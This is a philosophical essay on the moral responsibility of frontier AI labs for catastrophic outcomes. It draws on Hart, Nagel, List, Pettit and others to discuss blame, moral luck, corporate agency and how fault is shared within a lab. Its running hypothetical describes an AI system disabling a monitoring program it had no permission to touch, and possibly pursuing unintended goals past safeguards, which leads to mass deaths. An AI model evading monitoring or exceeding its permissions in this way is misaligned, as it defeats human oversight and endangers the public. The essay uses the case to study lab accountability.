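# The Moral Responsibility of Frontier AI Labs for Catastrophic Outcomes

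## What does it mean to call a lab responsible for a catastrophe?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only a few companies train such systems, because doing so takes huge data centres and a lot of money. The leaders of several of these companies have said that such systems could kill very many people, or everyone. In applied ethics, the question of their moral responsibility is whether such a company would deserve blame if a catastrophe happened, and what it owes other people beforehand. In this debate, "catastrophe" covers mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, and human extinction.

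Suppose a lab has a new system ready for release. One of the last safety tests checks whether the system stays within the permissions its operators give it. In 4 runs out of 50, the system switches off a monitoring program it has no permission to touch. The team that ran the test asks for three more months. A second team argues that a bug in the test environment caused the four bad runs. Management sides with the second team and releases the system. Five months later, copies of it run the control software of power and water companies in several countries. The networks fail in midwinter and stay down for weeks, and two million people die.

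Someone who then says that the lab is responsible could be making any of five claims:

1. The lab caused the deaths. Its release belongs in the explanation of why they happened.
2. The lab had a duty to prevent them. This is forward-looking responsibility, and the lab had it on the day of the release, when nobody had died.
3. The lab must explain itself. This is answerability: other people may properly ask why it released the system, and may hold a refusal to reply against it.
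4. The lab deserves blame, given what it knew and could have done.
5. The lab must pay. This is liability, a legal burden that may or may not follow moral fault.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship, because his drinking led to it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. The captain himself always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which is a claim about causes and leaves the charge of neglecting his duty where it was. A lab that pointed to the hard winter would be making the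 captain's reply. (The doctors' question has an awkward counterpart too, since it is disputed whether a company, as distinct from its staff, is the kind of agent that can bear blame at all.)

Some of the five claims can be true of a lab when others are false. People can cause harm without doing anything wrong, as in the town-centre stampede that List (2019) imagines in *Group Responsibility*, which an unforeseeable confluence of pedestrians sets off. People can also be answerable for harm without being to blame for it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, points out that if a driver hits your parked car, you will expect an explanation before you know whether the driver was at fault, and you may criticise a driver who walks off with a shrug. An obligation to pay can also exist without blame, because it may be unfair to leave the cost with the person who suffered the damage. So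 a lab could owe the public an explanation and money for a disaster it is not to blame for. It could also deserve blame for a release that harmed nobody.

The deaths in the example could have happened in any of three ways. The system might have pursued a goal its makers never wanted and disabled the safeguards in its way. A hostile group might have used the system to bring the networks down. Or the system might have made an ordinary mistake, which spread because the operators had connected it to too much. The lab's release of the system is one of the causes in all three cases, but what the lab could have foreseen and who else shares the fault differ considerably between them.

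### The conditions for blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for being morally responsible for an act, in the sense that opens a person to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* puts them as two questions: was this person acting freely, and was she aware of what she was doing? Duff describes two cases in which I break your Ming vase but am not to blame. In the first, a child barrels into me and I fall against the vase, so I lack control. In the second, I open a door without knowing that you have just put the vase behind it, and nobody could have expected me to know.

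For the knowledge condition, List requires only that an agent have the information needed to judge its choices, or "at least reasonable access" to it. The second clause matters most for a lab. Management did not know that the four bad runs were a true warning, but it could have learned more by waiting three months, and whether its ignorance excuses it depends on whether that wait was reasonable to expect. Van de Poel and Sand note that we may be unable to learn of certain risks until they have occurred, and that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. If the networks had failed through a mechanism that no test of the day could have revealed, the lab would have a real excuse with respect to that mechanism. That excuse would be weaker if the lab knew in general terms that its system had dangers it could not list and still connected it to water supplies.

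Control raises a similar puzzle. When the networks went down, the copies were running on other companies' machines, and the lab may have had no way to stop them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, Aristotle counted drunkenness among the conditions that excuse, though perhaps we can blame people for getting drunk. Similarly, the lab did control the release, and its inability to stop the copies five months later was one of the things it had to weigh when it decided.

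Control and knowledge are still not enough for blame, because the act must also be a wrong for which the agent has no justification and no excuse. Duff uses the example of the damaged car to distinguish justification from excuse. If I hit your car because I swerved to avoid a small boy, I was justified, because I did the right thing. If I hit it because my steering failed, although I maintain my car conscientiously, I have an excuse, because hitting your car was bad but I was not at fault. I would have no justification if I had swerved to avoid a snail, and no excuse if I had neglected my car for years. A lab might plead that its system was urgently needed to contain an epidemic, which is at least the right sort of reason, or that a competitor's launch was two weeks away, which looks more like swerving to avoid a snail. It might plead that the test misled everyone, and then have to admit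 that it had cut the testing budget. As Duff stresses, a lab that offers either a justification or an excuse concedes that it has something to answer for.

### The ladder of fault

Blame also comes in degrees, and criminal law has the clearest scale. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US legislatures, ranks four states of mind from most to least culpable.

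| State of mind | What it means for a harmful result | The lab in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the actor's aim | Management wants the networks to fail |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain | Management has no wish for the deaths but sees that the release will bring them |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Management thinks the four bad runs may well be a true warning, and releases anyway |
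| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk, and is not | Management accepts the story about the bug without checking, and never sees the danger |

Nobody seriously accuses the labs of aiming at mass death, or of being practically certain that they will cause it, so the argument is about recklessness and negligence. Under the Code, both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, but only recklessness requires awareness of the risk. A manager who put the chance that the warning was real at one in ten, and went ahead without a good enough reason, was reckless. A manager who honestly believed that the chance was nil was at most negligent. This distinction can seem to reward ignorance, since a lab that tests thoroughly and records its worries may be judged more culpable than a careless rival. The Code partly addresses this by treating someone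 who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. Moral judgement can go further, because deciding to skip a test for fear of the result is itself a conscious decision about risk.

The Code sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. Under the Code, the judgment depends on the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the actor knew, so it would be odd to read "substantial" as a matter of probability alone. A one in a hundred chance of scratching a car is minor, but the same chance of killing two million people amounts to 20,000 expected deaths (0.01 × 2,000,000), which few purposes could justify.

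Law and morality differ most often over negligence. In *What Does It Say About Me?*, Greenberg describes a doctor who prescribes a drug her patient is allergic to because she neglected to find out about the allergy. We readily blame her, but criminal law often punishes such negligence only when it is very serious, if at all. So a lab might deserve a great deal of blame even if it had broken no criminal law.

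### What changes with extinction

Most of these practices require survivors. An inquiry needs investigators and compensation needs a claimant, though money would stop being an adequate remedy long before everyone had died. Billions of people could still demand an explanation after two million deaths, but nobody could after extinction. The lab might still deserve blame, as an undiscovered murderer does, but no one would be left to blame it.

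This doesn't affect the lab's duty to prevent the catastrophe, because the lab has that duty beforehand. To be useful, a judgement of the lab must also come beforehand, and it must assess the decision: what the lab knew, what it could have found out, what else it could have done, and why it took the risk. Nagel (1979) gives an everyday example in *Moral Luck*, where someone has carelessly left a baby in a bath with the water running. As he bounds up the stairs, he already knows that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that otherwise he has merely been careless. Other people can make the same conditional judgement before the result is known, as easily as he can. On the morning of the release, a regulator or a newspaper could say that if the warning is real, the imagined lab is doing something terrible with the evidence already in its possession.

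Results would in any case be a poor guide to whether a lab was right to risk human extinction, because only survivors can look back on the outcome. Suppose a lab makes ten releases, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. The chance that none of them does so is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. We should therefore expect a clean record from this lab even if it was wrong to take the risk.

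### Two labs, one gamble

It is less obvious that the outcome should not affect blame. Suppose labs A and B have the same system, the same four bad runs and the same argument between two teams. Both release it, each taking a 1 per cent chance of killing two million people. A's system works well and makes the lab rich, while B's kills the two million. Is B more to blame?

Courts and ordinary people treat risk-takers as though the outcome affects how much they are to blame. Nagel compares two equally reckless drunk drivers whose cars swerve onto the pavement. One hits nobody and has committed a much lesser offence than the other, who kills pedestrians and will probably be prosecuted for manslaughter. Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where we still judge someone for what he did even though a significant part of it depended on things outside his control. This conflicts with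 a principle that seems just as plain, that two people should not be judged differently in moral terms if they differ only in things beyond their control. Nagel thought the conflict had no satisfactory solution.

The case for blaming A and B equally starts from that principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) collects several arguments that strengthen it. Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, B is responsible for more things than A, including two million deaths, but is not more blameworthy. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach choosing a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can assess how well she chose, given the odds, without knowing whether the ball went in, and he sees no reason why moral assessment could not work the same way. Matthew Talbert notes that philosophers disagree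 about how much each of two assassins contributes to a death when either shot would have killed, and argues that it would be strange if we had to settle that dispute before judging how wicked each assassin was. The same point applies to B, whose disaster also depended on a cold winter and some badly run utilities.

In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, participants who read pairs of stories that differed only in outcome tended to find both agents equally blameworthy. Participants who read only one story blamed the agent more when the harm was worse, almost entirely because they judged the agent more negligent. They seem to have inferred carelessness from the damage. After a disaster, the public is in the second group's position. People see B's catastrophe but not A's identical file, so they will probably exaggerate B's fault and will never examine A's.

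On the other side, Michael Moore points out that we resent people who succeed in doing harm more than those who fail, and that we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also denies that B was unlucky in the sense that matters. In ordinary speech, luck means something freakish, like a sudden gale that deflects a bullet. B's outcome was not freakish, because its own test team had described the risk to it.

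A second argument on this side seems to me harder to answer. If we ignore luck in results when we assign blame, we need a reason not to ignore luck in circumstances too. The managers of a hypothetical lab C would have released the system on the same evidence, but by luck they never had the computing power to build it. Zimmerman accepts that we should ignore both kinds of luck, and his view implies that C is as blameworthy as B, although there is nothing that C is responsible for. Many philosophers find this unbelievable, and Nagel feared that if we kept excluding luck in this way, there would be nothing left to judge morally.

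A defender of equal blame can distinguish A and B, which each chose to expose millions of people to danger, from C, which only would have. This distinction needs more defence than it usually gets, but it matches what people at risk have reason to care about, which is whether someone chose to endanger them. On balance, the equal-blame view seems better for labs, provided that it concerns only the degree of blame. B still has far more to answer for and to repair. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice strictly requires, and B's leaders would be worse people if they dismissed the catastrophe by saying it had been unlikely.

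Beyond equal treatment, a lab might hope that success would vindicate it. Bernard Williams's essay on moral luck, reproduced on the Information Philosopher site, comes closest to supporting that hope. Williams imagines a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons people with claims on him in order to paint, though he cannot know whether he has the gift. Williams holds that only success could justify the choice, and only in retrospect. A lab that cured most cancers with its risky system might justify itself the same way. But Williams adds that even a successful Gauguin has no right to have the people he wronged accept his justification, and the lab would have put billions of people at risk. Nagel, who gives results a large place in moral judgement, makes an exception for acts "so risky, that no results can make them all right". A gamble with human extinction is a natural candidate. Gauguin's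 family could reproach him if he failed, but extinction would leave no one to reproach the lab, so people who judged such gambles only by their results could never condemn one.

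## Can a company be to blame, beyond the people in it?

In 1987 a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operator, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards. One commentator called the whole company "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths, because it first required a liable individual, and the sloppiness belonged to the organisation. The philosopher Philip Pettit used the case in a 2007 article, *Responsibility Incorporated*. List, his co-author on the book *Group Agency* (2011), also uses it, and says the law in effect treated the sinking as a natural disaster.

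Philosophers disagree about whether the law missed anything. Individualists hold that only human beings can be responsible. They would add up what each manager and sailor did wrong and accept that there was no more blame to assign, even if the total seemed too small for two hundred deaths. Collectivists hold that an organised group can be responsible in its own right, in extreme cases even when none of its members is. If the individualists are right, "the lab is to blame" is at best shorthand for claims about executives, engineers and investors.

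Collectivists need a separate argument that a company is the kind of thing that can deserve blame, because a gap in individual blame doesn't show that it can. In the ferry case, the argument from the gap is that somebody must be to blame for so many deaths, no individual is to blame for enough of it, and so the company must be. List rejects this argument, although he is a collectivist. It may be "simply an unfortunate fact about morality" that blame sometimes falls short of the harm. Nobody was to blame for the stampede in his town-centre example, and an individualist can say the same of the ferry. Hein Duijf suggested to List that gaps at least give us a reason to revise something in our theory of responsibility, but that revision could be to judge individuals more strictly.

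### How a group can be an agent

A company can be blamed for an act only if it is able to act. Peter French, who began defending corporate responsibility in 1979, based his account on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that this structure consists of an organisational chart, which sets out the company's positions and their levels, and rules for telling the company's decisions from the personal decisions of the people on the chart.

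Suppose a lab's rules let the head of deployment release a system once the safety committee has approved it. When she does so, the lab has released the system. If an engineer copies the system to a public website without approval, the system is also public, but the lab has had a leak. French's rules explain the difference. These rules must include unofficial ones, since companies often make decisions in ways that no organizational chart records, and French allows for rules that are only implicit in company policy.

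French first claimed that corporations were full moral persons, with all the rights and duties of human beings. John Ladd objected that this lowered the status of actual persons, and French now calls corporations "moral actors". He still holds that they act intentionally, for reasons of their own.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states that set goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. One example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get some. A lab can fit the same pattern. It might officially hold that a system is safe, aim to launch it before the summer, and book data centres on that basis. List admits that even a thermostat can meet this definition, so a company can be an agent in this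 sense without having feelings or a mind like ours.

The obvious objection is that this is only a way of speaking. Anthony Quinton thought that groups have beliefs and attitudes only metaphorically. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions, he wrote, is to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. List agrees that the working class may be too amorphous to be an agent, but he thinks that firms and states are different. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit based on their beliefs about the market. In models of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were players with aims and expectations. If our best explanations of a thing's behaviour require it to have some property, List argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really does, which is the same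 kind of reason we have for believing in electromagnetic fields.

This argument depends heavily on whether we need the property to explain what companies do. Quinton could accept that talk of a company's aims is convenient but insist that a long enough account of its managers and shareholders would explain just as much. To answer him, collectivists need cases where translating claims about a company into claims about these people gives the wrong result.

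Joel Feinberg gives the example of a philosophy department that agreed to supervise a student's dissertation. The two professors who were going to do it have left, and none of the others is willing to read it. The department has broken its promise, even though none of the remaining professors has broken a promise of their own. Similarly, a lab that promised a regulator it would keep a monitoring program running would still be bound by that promise after everyone who made it had left.

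### A release that most of the committee rejects

Voting provides a stricter case. Suppose a lab's rules say that it will release a system if and only if its safety test can be trusted and its safeguards suffice. A committee of three has to decide.

| | Can the test be trusted? | Do the safeguards suffice? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
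| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. The committee votes two to one that the test can be trusted, two to one that the safeguards suffice, and two to one against a release. But the lab's rules require a release if the test can be trusted and the safeguards suffice.

The group can resolve this conflict in two ways. It can vote directly on release and refuse, but then it has no reason to give, since it is on record as accepting both conditions. Or it can vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results, which is called the premise-based procedure. Here, that means releasing a system that two of the three members think the lab should withhold. A lab could adopt this procedure without much thought, by deciding the two questions at separate meetings and treating the release as a formality.

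The problem isn't rare. If the three members answered each question by tossing a coin, this pattern would appear in 6 of the 64 equally likely sets of answers, or about 9 per cent. List also reports the general result that no democratic group that wants consistent views on connected questions can always follow its majority on every one.

With three conditions, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In List's version, a court must find a defendant liable if he did a certain act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the court finds the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he isn't. If the lab's rules had a third condition, such as that staff could switch the system off quickly,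 the lab could release a system against the judgement of every committee member.

This is a good answer to Quinton. "The committee judged that release was justified" can't mean that most of its members judged so, because most of them judged the opposite. Their opinions about release aren't even enough to work out the committee's judgement, since we also need to know the procedure and how they voted on the conditions. An individualist can still point out that the votes and the procedure together completely determine the result, and that people cast the votes and chose the procedure. The example therefore rules out a simple translation of group judgements into members' judgements, but not every attempt to explain groups through individuals.

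It shows much less about blame. The release may have been the right decision, since the same pattern can occur when a committee decides well. If it was wrong, there may still be plenty of individual fault. Adler voted for release on both counts. Brandt and Costa could have pointed out that most of the committee was against release, and somebody chose a procedure that hid this. List notes that a person may bear responsibility for an outcome without having voted for it, for example by strategically abstaining. A group could also follow the whole procedure without being able to consider whether anything was right or wrong.

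### What more does blame require?

List adds three conditions for being what Pettit calls "fit to be held responsible":

- Moral agency: the entity is an intentional agent that can judge its choices as right or wrong and let those judgements guide it.
- Relevant information: it has, or could reasonably get, the information that such judgements need.
- Free choice: it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

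For List's purposes, each of these conditions is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Many animals are intentional agents but fail the first condition, which is why we don't blame them. *Group Agency* gives a similar version, but adds that the choice must be morally significant. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, applies that version to Volkswagen's deliberate violation of emissions laws. The violation harmed other people, the company understood that harm, and nobody forced it to break the law.

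According to List, a company satisfies the moral-agency condition if it has procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. Whether it has them depends entirely on how people have designed it, so some companies may not satisfy the condition. Pettit gives a shorter argument for companies in general in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. His premises are that corporations are conversable agents, which roughly means agents we can reason with, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do.

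Ladd doubted that procedures could ever amount to moral agency. He thought an organisation could build moral limits into the way it pursues its goals, much as one might program a computer, but that full moral agency involves forming one's own values as part of becoming a particular self. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that many people fall short of that standard and are still responsible. This seems right, because we blame people for dangerous driving without asking whether they worked out their own reasons for valuing human life. It is enough that they could follow the rules of the road and understand what happens when a car hits someone.

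List calls free choice the "trickier" condition. He thinks it requires at least that the agent had alternatives and that its own intentions made the difference to what it did, so that the act was not a fluke like a muscle spasm. He thinks companies can meet both requirements. When a company takes a risk that ends in disaster, its board may have discussed the safer option and dismissed it.

### The individualist reply

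Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that a company is ultimately a group of people in various working relationships, who write its policies, carry them out and supervise one another. In his view, each of them is responsible to the extent that they took part. He accepts that a company may have to compensate its victims, and that it may be vicariously liable when there is no individual to punish. He and Pettit could therefore agree that Townsend Thoresen should pay compensation but disagree about whether it was guilty.

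In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) develop the individualist case. They mainly argue against modelling the responsibility of robots on that of companies, but several of their arguments concern companies themselves. They reject Pettit's idea of a "shortfall" in responsibility, because a bad event doesn't create a fixed amount of blame that somebody has to receive. Pettit had also warned that if we never blame companies, people will set them up to do harm for which no individual is fully responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that those people would be to blame for setting up such a company. This answer works well when the founders meant to escape blame, but less well for a lab whose founders had good intentions and whose procedures slowly got worse under a series of managers.

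They then offer a dilemma. If the people who carried out a bad corporate act are to blame for it, the company isn't, because it can act only through its members and so could not have done anything else. We would likewise excuse a man who can't help committing a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered his brain. If none of the people are to blame, we still can't blame the company unless its own attitudes brought the harm about in the right way. They imagine a Mafia boss who intends to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can do so, his toddler picks up a loaded gun, takes it for a toy and shoots the rival dead. The boss wanted this death and a member of his family caused it, but the boss didn't murder him.

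The comparison with the neuroscientist is weak. The neuroscientist overrides a man who would otherwise have made up his own mind, but a company has no other mind for its managers to override. When they follow its procedures, the company is making its decision. List compares the members of a group to parts of the body. My brain and muscles produce everything I do, but the act is mine, and I can't excuse it by saying that my brain made me do it. The comparison isn't perfect, because managers, unlike muscles, can refuse to cooperate, but that is a reason to blame the managers as well as the company. If blame doesn't come in a fixed amount, as Bhargava and Velasquez insist, blaming the managers fully need not reduce the company's blame.

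The requirement drawn from the wedding story is fair, and companies can often meet it. If a lab's launch deadline leads its testers to drop a check, and the missing check leads to a disaster, the lab's own policy caused the harm by shaping what its employees did. By contrast, someone who wants a man dead does not cause his death if a toddler happens to shoot him.

The best argument in the article is about excuses. A responsible agent can sometimes do harm and have an excuse, and Bhargava and Velasquez say that collectivists have never explained when a company has one. Suppose BP seemed to be to blame for an oil spill, and we then learned that a foreign government's mole had caused it. BP would plainly not be to blame, and collectivists would need to explain what we had been wrong about. By French's rules, we were wrong to think the spill was BP's act, just as it would be wrong to call the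 midnight leak the lab's release.

They also ask for a harder case, in which a group has an excuse for a bad act and its members' own attitudes don't fully account for the attitudes behind that act. List's court can supply one. Suppose the contract was a forgery that no court could have detected, and the one judge who thought it invalid had a different, mistaken reason. The court has wronged the defendant, but it has an excuse because it had no reasonable way of discovering the forgery. The case also meets the condition about members' attitudes, because no individual judge believed the verdict. So collectivists can allow for excuses, although they have done less to describe them than they should have.

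Some people will still doubt that anything but a human being can be to blame. In 1986, Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that had replaced everyone in it with computers, even the managers who did its planning, and he thought it would run much as before. If that company poisoned a river, a collectivist could blame the company itself, while an individualist would look for the people who had set it up. More facts about companies probably wouldn't settle that disagreement.

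There is an older moral objection as well. In 1948 H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) reports that later critics share his worry that it blames people for what others did. But List's view doesn't have this consequence. As Virginia Held pointed out in 1970, an organised group can be responsible for a failure without any particular member being responsible for it. To blame a lab is not to blame its receptionist. (How much blame its executives and researchers deserve is a further question.)

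### Blame without guilt

According to Piovarchy, Thompson argues that we can't blame a company, even one that acts and chooses, because it can't feel guilt. When we blame wrongdoers, we want them to see what they did as their victims see it, which means feeling guilt and remorse, not just displaying them. A company can believe that it culpably broke a rule, and it can apologise, but it can't care about the people it hurt, because its attitudes are about propositions, not people. On this view, a company is outside the moral community and is something for us to manage.

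List couldn't reply that companies have feelings, because he thinks group agents have no conscious experience. He concludes that companies have no rights for their own sake, only rights that serve human beings. On his view, a company can owe us a great deal without mattering morally in itself.

Piovarchy raises another difficulty for List and Pettit with the example of ACME Co., whose constitution prevents it from considering the environment whenever this would cost it money. ACME destroys forest in the Amazon and pollutes the villagers' groundwater, knowing that the pollution will hurt them. On List and Pettit's criteria, ACME appears to have an excuse, because it is unable to treat the harm as a reason to stop. But the villagers would hardly accept this excuse. Piovarchy contrasts ACME with Wonka Co., which poisons a river because it doesn't know that its waste is harmful and has no reason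 to check. Most of us would excuse Wonka and blame ACME, although in a sense neither could have done the right thing.

Piovarchy explains this with an attributionist theory of responsibility, on which we deserve blame when what we do expresses an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason. Lack of control usually excuses us because it usually means that our conduct expresses no such judgement. Someone who can't swim and fails to save a drowning child, for example, reveals nothing bad about her attitude to the child. ACME's inability doesn't excuse it in this way, because dumping the poison when it knows the effects expresses the judgement that harm to the villagers is no reason to refrain, and the villagers blame it for that judgement.

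A company can make such a judgement without feeling anything, so on this theory it doesn't need to feel guilt to deserve blame. Piovarchy also points out that guilt generally comes after the wrong, so a lack of guilt can't make the act innocent. On this view, blame is a form of protest against the judgement behind the wrong. The protest is meant for other people as well as the wrongdoer, so it can have a point even if the wrongdoer never feels anything. This fits how people treat companies. They often become less angry when a company apologises, repairs the damage and shows that the wrong won't happen again, and angrier when it refuses.

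Thompson could answer that the capacity for guilt is what matters, whether or not the wrongdoer feels any on a given occasion. Philosophers have a similar dispute about psychopaths. Some excuse them because they can't understand moral reasons, and others blame them because they understand that they are causing pain and don't count it as a reason to stop. Anyone who excuses the psychopath will probably excuse ACME too. Another way to blame ACME is to trace its fault back to a time when it could have avoided becoming so insensitive. Piovarchy objects that the villagers blame it for poisoning them, not for letting itself become insensitive years before.

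The attributionist account seems better for companies that know what harm they are doing. It also removes a bad incentive. If blame always required the capacity to act for moral reasons, the founders of a lab could protect it from blame by writing a constitution that prohibited it from ever delaying a launch for safety. The founders themselves would be to blame, but they might be dead or have left long ago. List would deal with such a company earlier. He suggests that powerful groups in high-stakes settings should have to show, before they get a charter or licence, that they have procedures that make them fit to bear responsibility. On this view, Townsend Thoresen should not have been allowed to run ferries if it lacked such procedures.

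### Does a frontier lab meet the conditions?

Most leading labs have a safety framework, published rules on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Suppose the lab with the four bad test runs had committed in its framework not to release a system that tampers with its own monitoring until the lab understands why. This commitment is a moral judgement about the lab's own choices, and it belongs to the lab in French's sense, because the lab's procedures produced it and it applies to whoever holds the relevant posts.

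Publishing such a rule doesn't prove much by itself, since a company can publish a rule that nobody consults. A lab gives better evidence of moral agency if it applies the rule even when doing so hurts its business, for example by giving the test team its three months and missing a launch. The capacity to revise the rule is better evidence still. A lab might decide after an accident that its threshold was too lax, or after a year of false alarms that it was too strict. In either case it would be reasoning about what its limits should be, which is fairly close to what Ladd thought organisations couldn't do. If the lab relaxed the rule every time it got in the way of a launch, we would have to doubt that the rule guided it at all. An attributionist would add that the pattern showed what the lab cared about.

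A lab that does these things can't plausibly claim to be unable to make moral judgements. If it then breaks its rule, it has failed to use that ability. A rival with no published rules also meets the condition, because the condition concerns what an organisation is able to do, and a company that can write a product strategy can write a safety rule.

The information condition is easier to meet. List thinks that a company is at least as well placed as any individual to find out the likely effects of what it does, and a lab can run tests on its own system that few outsiders could. The condition is harder to apply when information doesn't reach the people in the lab who make the decisions. Suppose the test team's report had sat in a middle manager's inbox, so that nobody with authority over the release had heard of the four bad runs. The executives might have an excuse, if they had no reason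 to suspect that anything was missing. The lab's excuse would be much weaker, because some of its own staff had the information and it could have arranged for warnings to reach the executives, so it had reasonable access to what it needed to know. The collectivist view makes a practical difference here, because the lab may be more to blame than any of the people we could name.

The lab also seems to have had a free choice. It could have waited, and its management discussed waiting but decided to release the system. Competition makes this less certain. A lab might say that any company that waits three months will lose its customers and investors to one that doesn't, so waiting was never a real option. Piovarchy would excuse a company that fails to help people because the law prohibits it or because it lacks the means. Losing money to a rival isn't obviously like either of these, since the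 lab could still have waited and accepted the loss. But if waiting would have ended the company, and another lab would have released an equally dangerous system in the same month, it is less clear how much its freedom to wait mattered.

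## How is blame shared among executives, researchers and investors?

If a lab is to blame for a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that everyone in it is to blame, or that anyone in particular is. Hundreds of people will have worked on the system, and most of them will have done only a small part of the work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

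Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, asking what they caused and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that would blame a minister for things she couldn't have known about and excuse the advisers who did know. He also rejected holding everyone responsible, because that would ignore the difference between an official who pushed a bad policy and one who fought it.

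### One release, five people

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees give an exact test for doing this in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012). On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

- Agency: she can make plans, act on them and tell right from wrong.
- Causal contribution: something she did helped to bring the outcome about.
- Avoidance: she had a reasonable chance to act in a way that would not have contributed.

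Suppose the lab with the four bad test runs can release a system only if the chief executive proposes it and a majority of its five directors agree. An investor who financed the lab two years earlier has told the chief executive that the next round of funding depends on a launch before summer. The chief executive reads both teams' reports and proposes the release. The safety lead writes to the board asking for three more months. The board approves the release four to one, and an engineer sets up the servers.

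The chief executive meets all three conditions, since the board couldn't have voted without his proposal. A director who voted yes also contributed, by a test that Braham and van Hees take from legal theory, even though the release would have passed by three votes to two without her. On this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result. Her vote and any two of the other yes votes were enough to pass the release, and those two would not have been enough without hers. She could have avoided contributing by voting no. If we accepted the excuse that she made no difference, we would have to accept it from all four directors who voted yes, which would mean that none of them helped to approve the release.

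How much blame the safety lead bears depends on what he did after he objected. If he only wrote the letter, he contributed nothing to the decision and tried to stop it. But if the lab's rules also required his signature and he signed under protest, he did contribute, and he could have refused. He might cite the letter in his defence, but it would also be the best evidence that he knew about the danger.

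The engineer also contributed, and she could have refused, though she might have lost her job. But blame also requires knowledge, so she has an excuse if she had never heard of the four bad runs and had no reason to ask about them. The investor helped pay for the system, but when he invested he could have known only that such systems might be dangerous in general. He is more to blame for his message about the launch date, because he sent it while the lab was deciding and it gave the chief executive a reason to side with the more convenient team. An investor who bought shares from another shareholder would have given the lab no money, and might have contributed nothing.

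### When nobody could have stopped it

A stricter test would hold a person responsible only if she could have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses this definition and includes clemency decisions among its examples. In many US states, a prisoner facing execution gets clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible for his death under the stricter test, because neither could have saved him without the other. Braham and van Hees's test gives the more believable answer that both are responsible, since each refusal was enough for the execution and each party could have supported clemency.

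The stricter test is still useful for designing procedures. If a lab lets either of two executives release a system alone, and both order the release, neither could have prevented it by refusing. If the release requires both executives' approval, either could have prevented it that way.

The order of decisions can matter as well. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men, who will be disqualified unless the woman and one of the men wear the same colour. If all three choose separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so a mismatch is her responsibility alone. A lab could achieve something similar by giving the final say to one person who has seen everyone else's judgement. (This is one reason for naming a decision owner, a person who has authority over a decision and answers for it.)

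In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees proved a theorem about groups that judge their options by several criteria, as a release committee does. A void is an outcome for which nobody is responsible, and responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. According to Jiang and Naumov, the theorem shows that any procedure in this setting that rules out both voids and fragmentation must be a dictatorship, meaning that one person's judgement always decides.

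A committee that releases a system against the judgement of all its members is an example of fragmentation. Each member helped to pass part of the case for release, but none accepted the whole case.

This theorem is less worrying than it may sound, because we can blame people for their own mistakes without first deciding who was responsible for the release as a whole. A member who assumed the test could be trusted, without checking, is responsible for that, and it may have been the worst mistake anyone made. The theorem also doesn't show that dictatorships make better decisions. A lab might reasonably accept some fragmentation to avoid giving one person sole control over a dangerous release.

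### Why more culprits don't mean less blame for each

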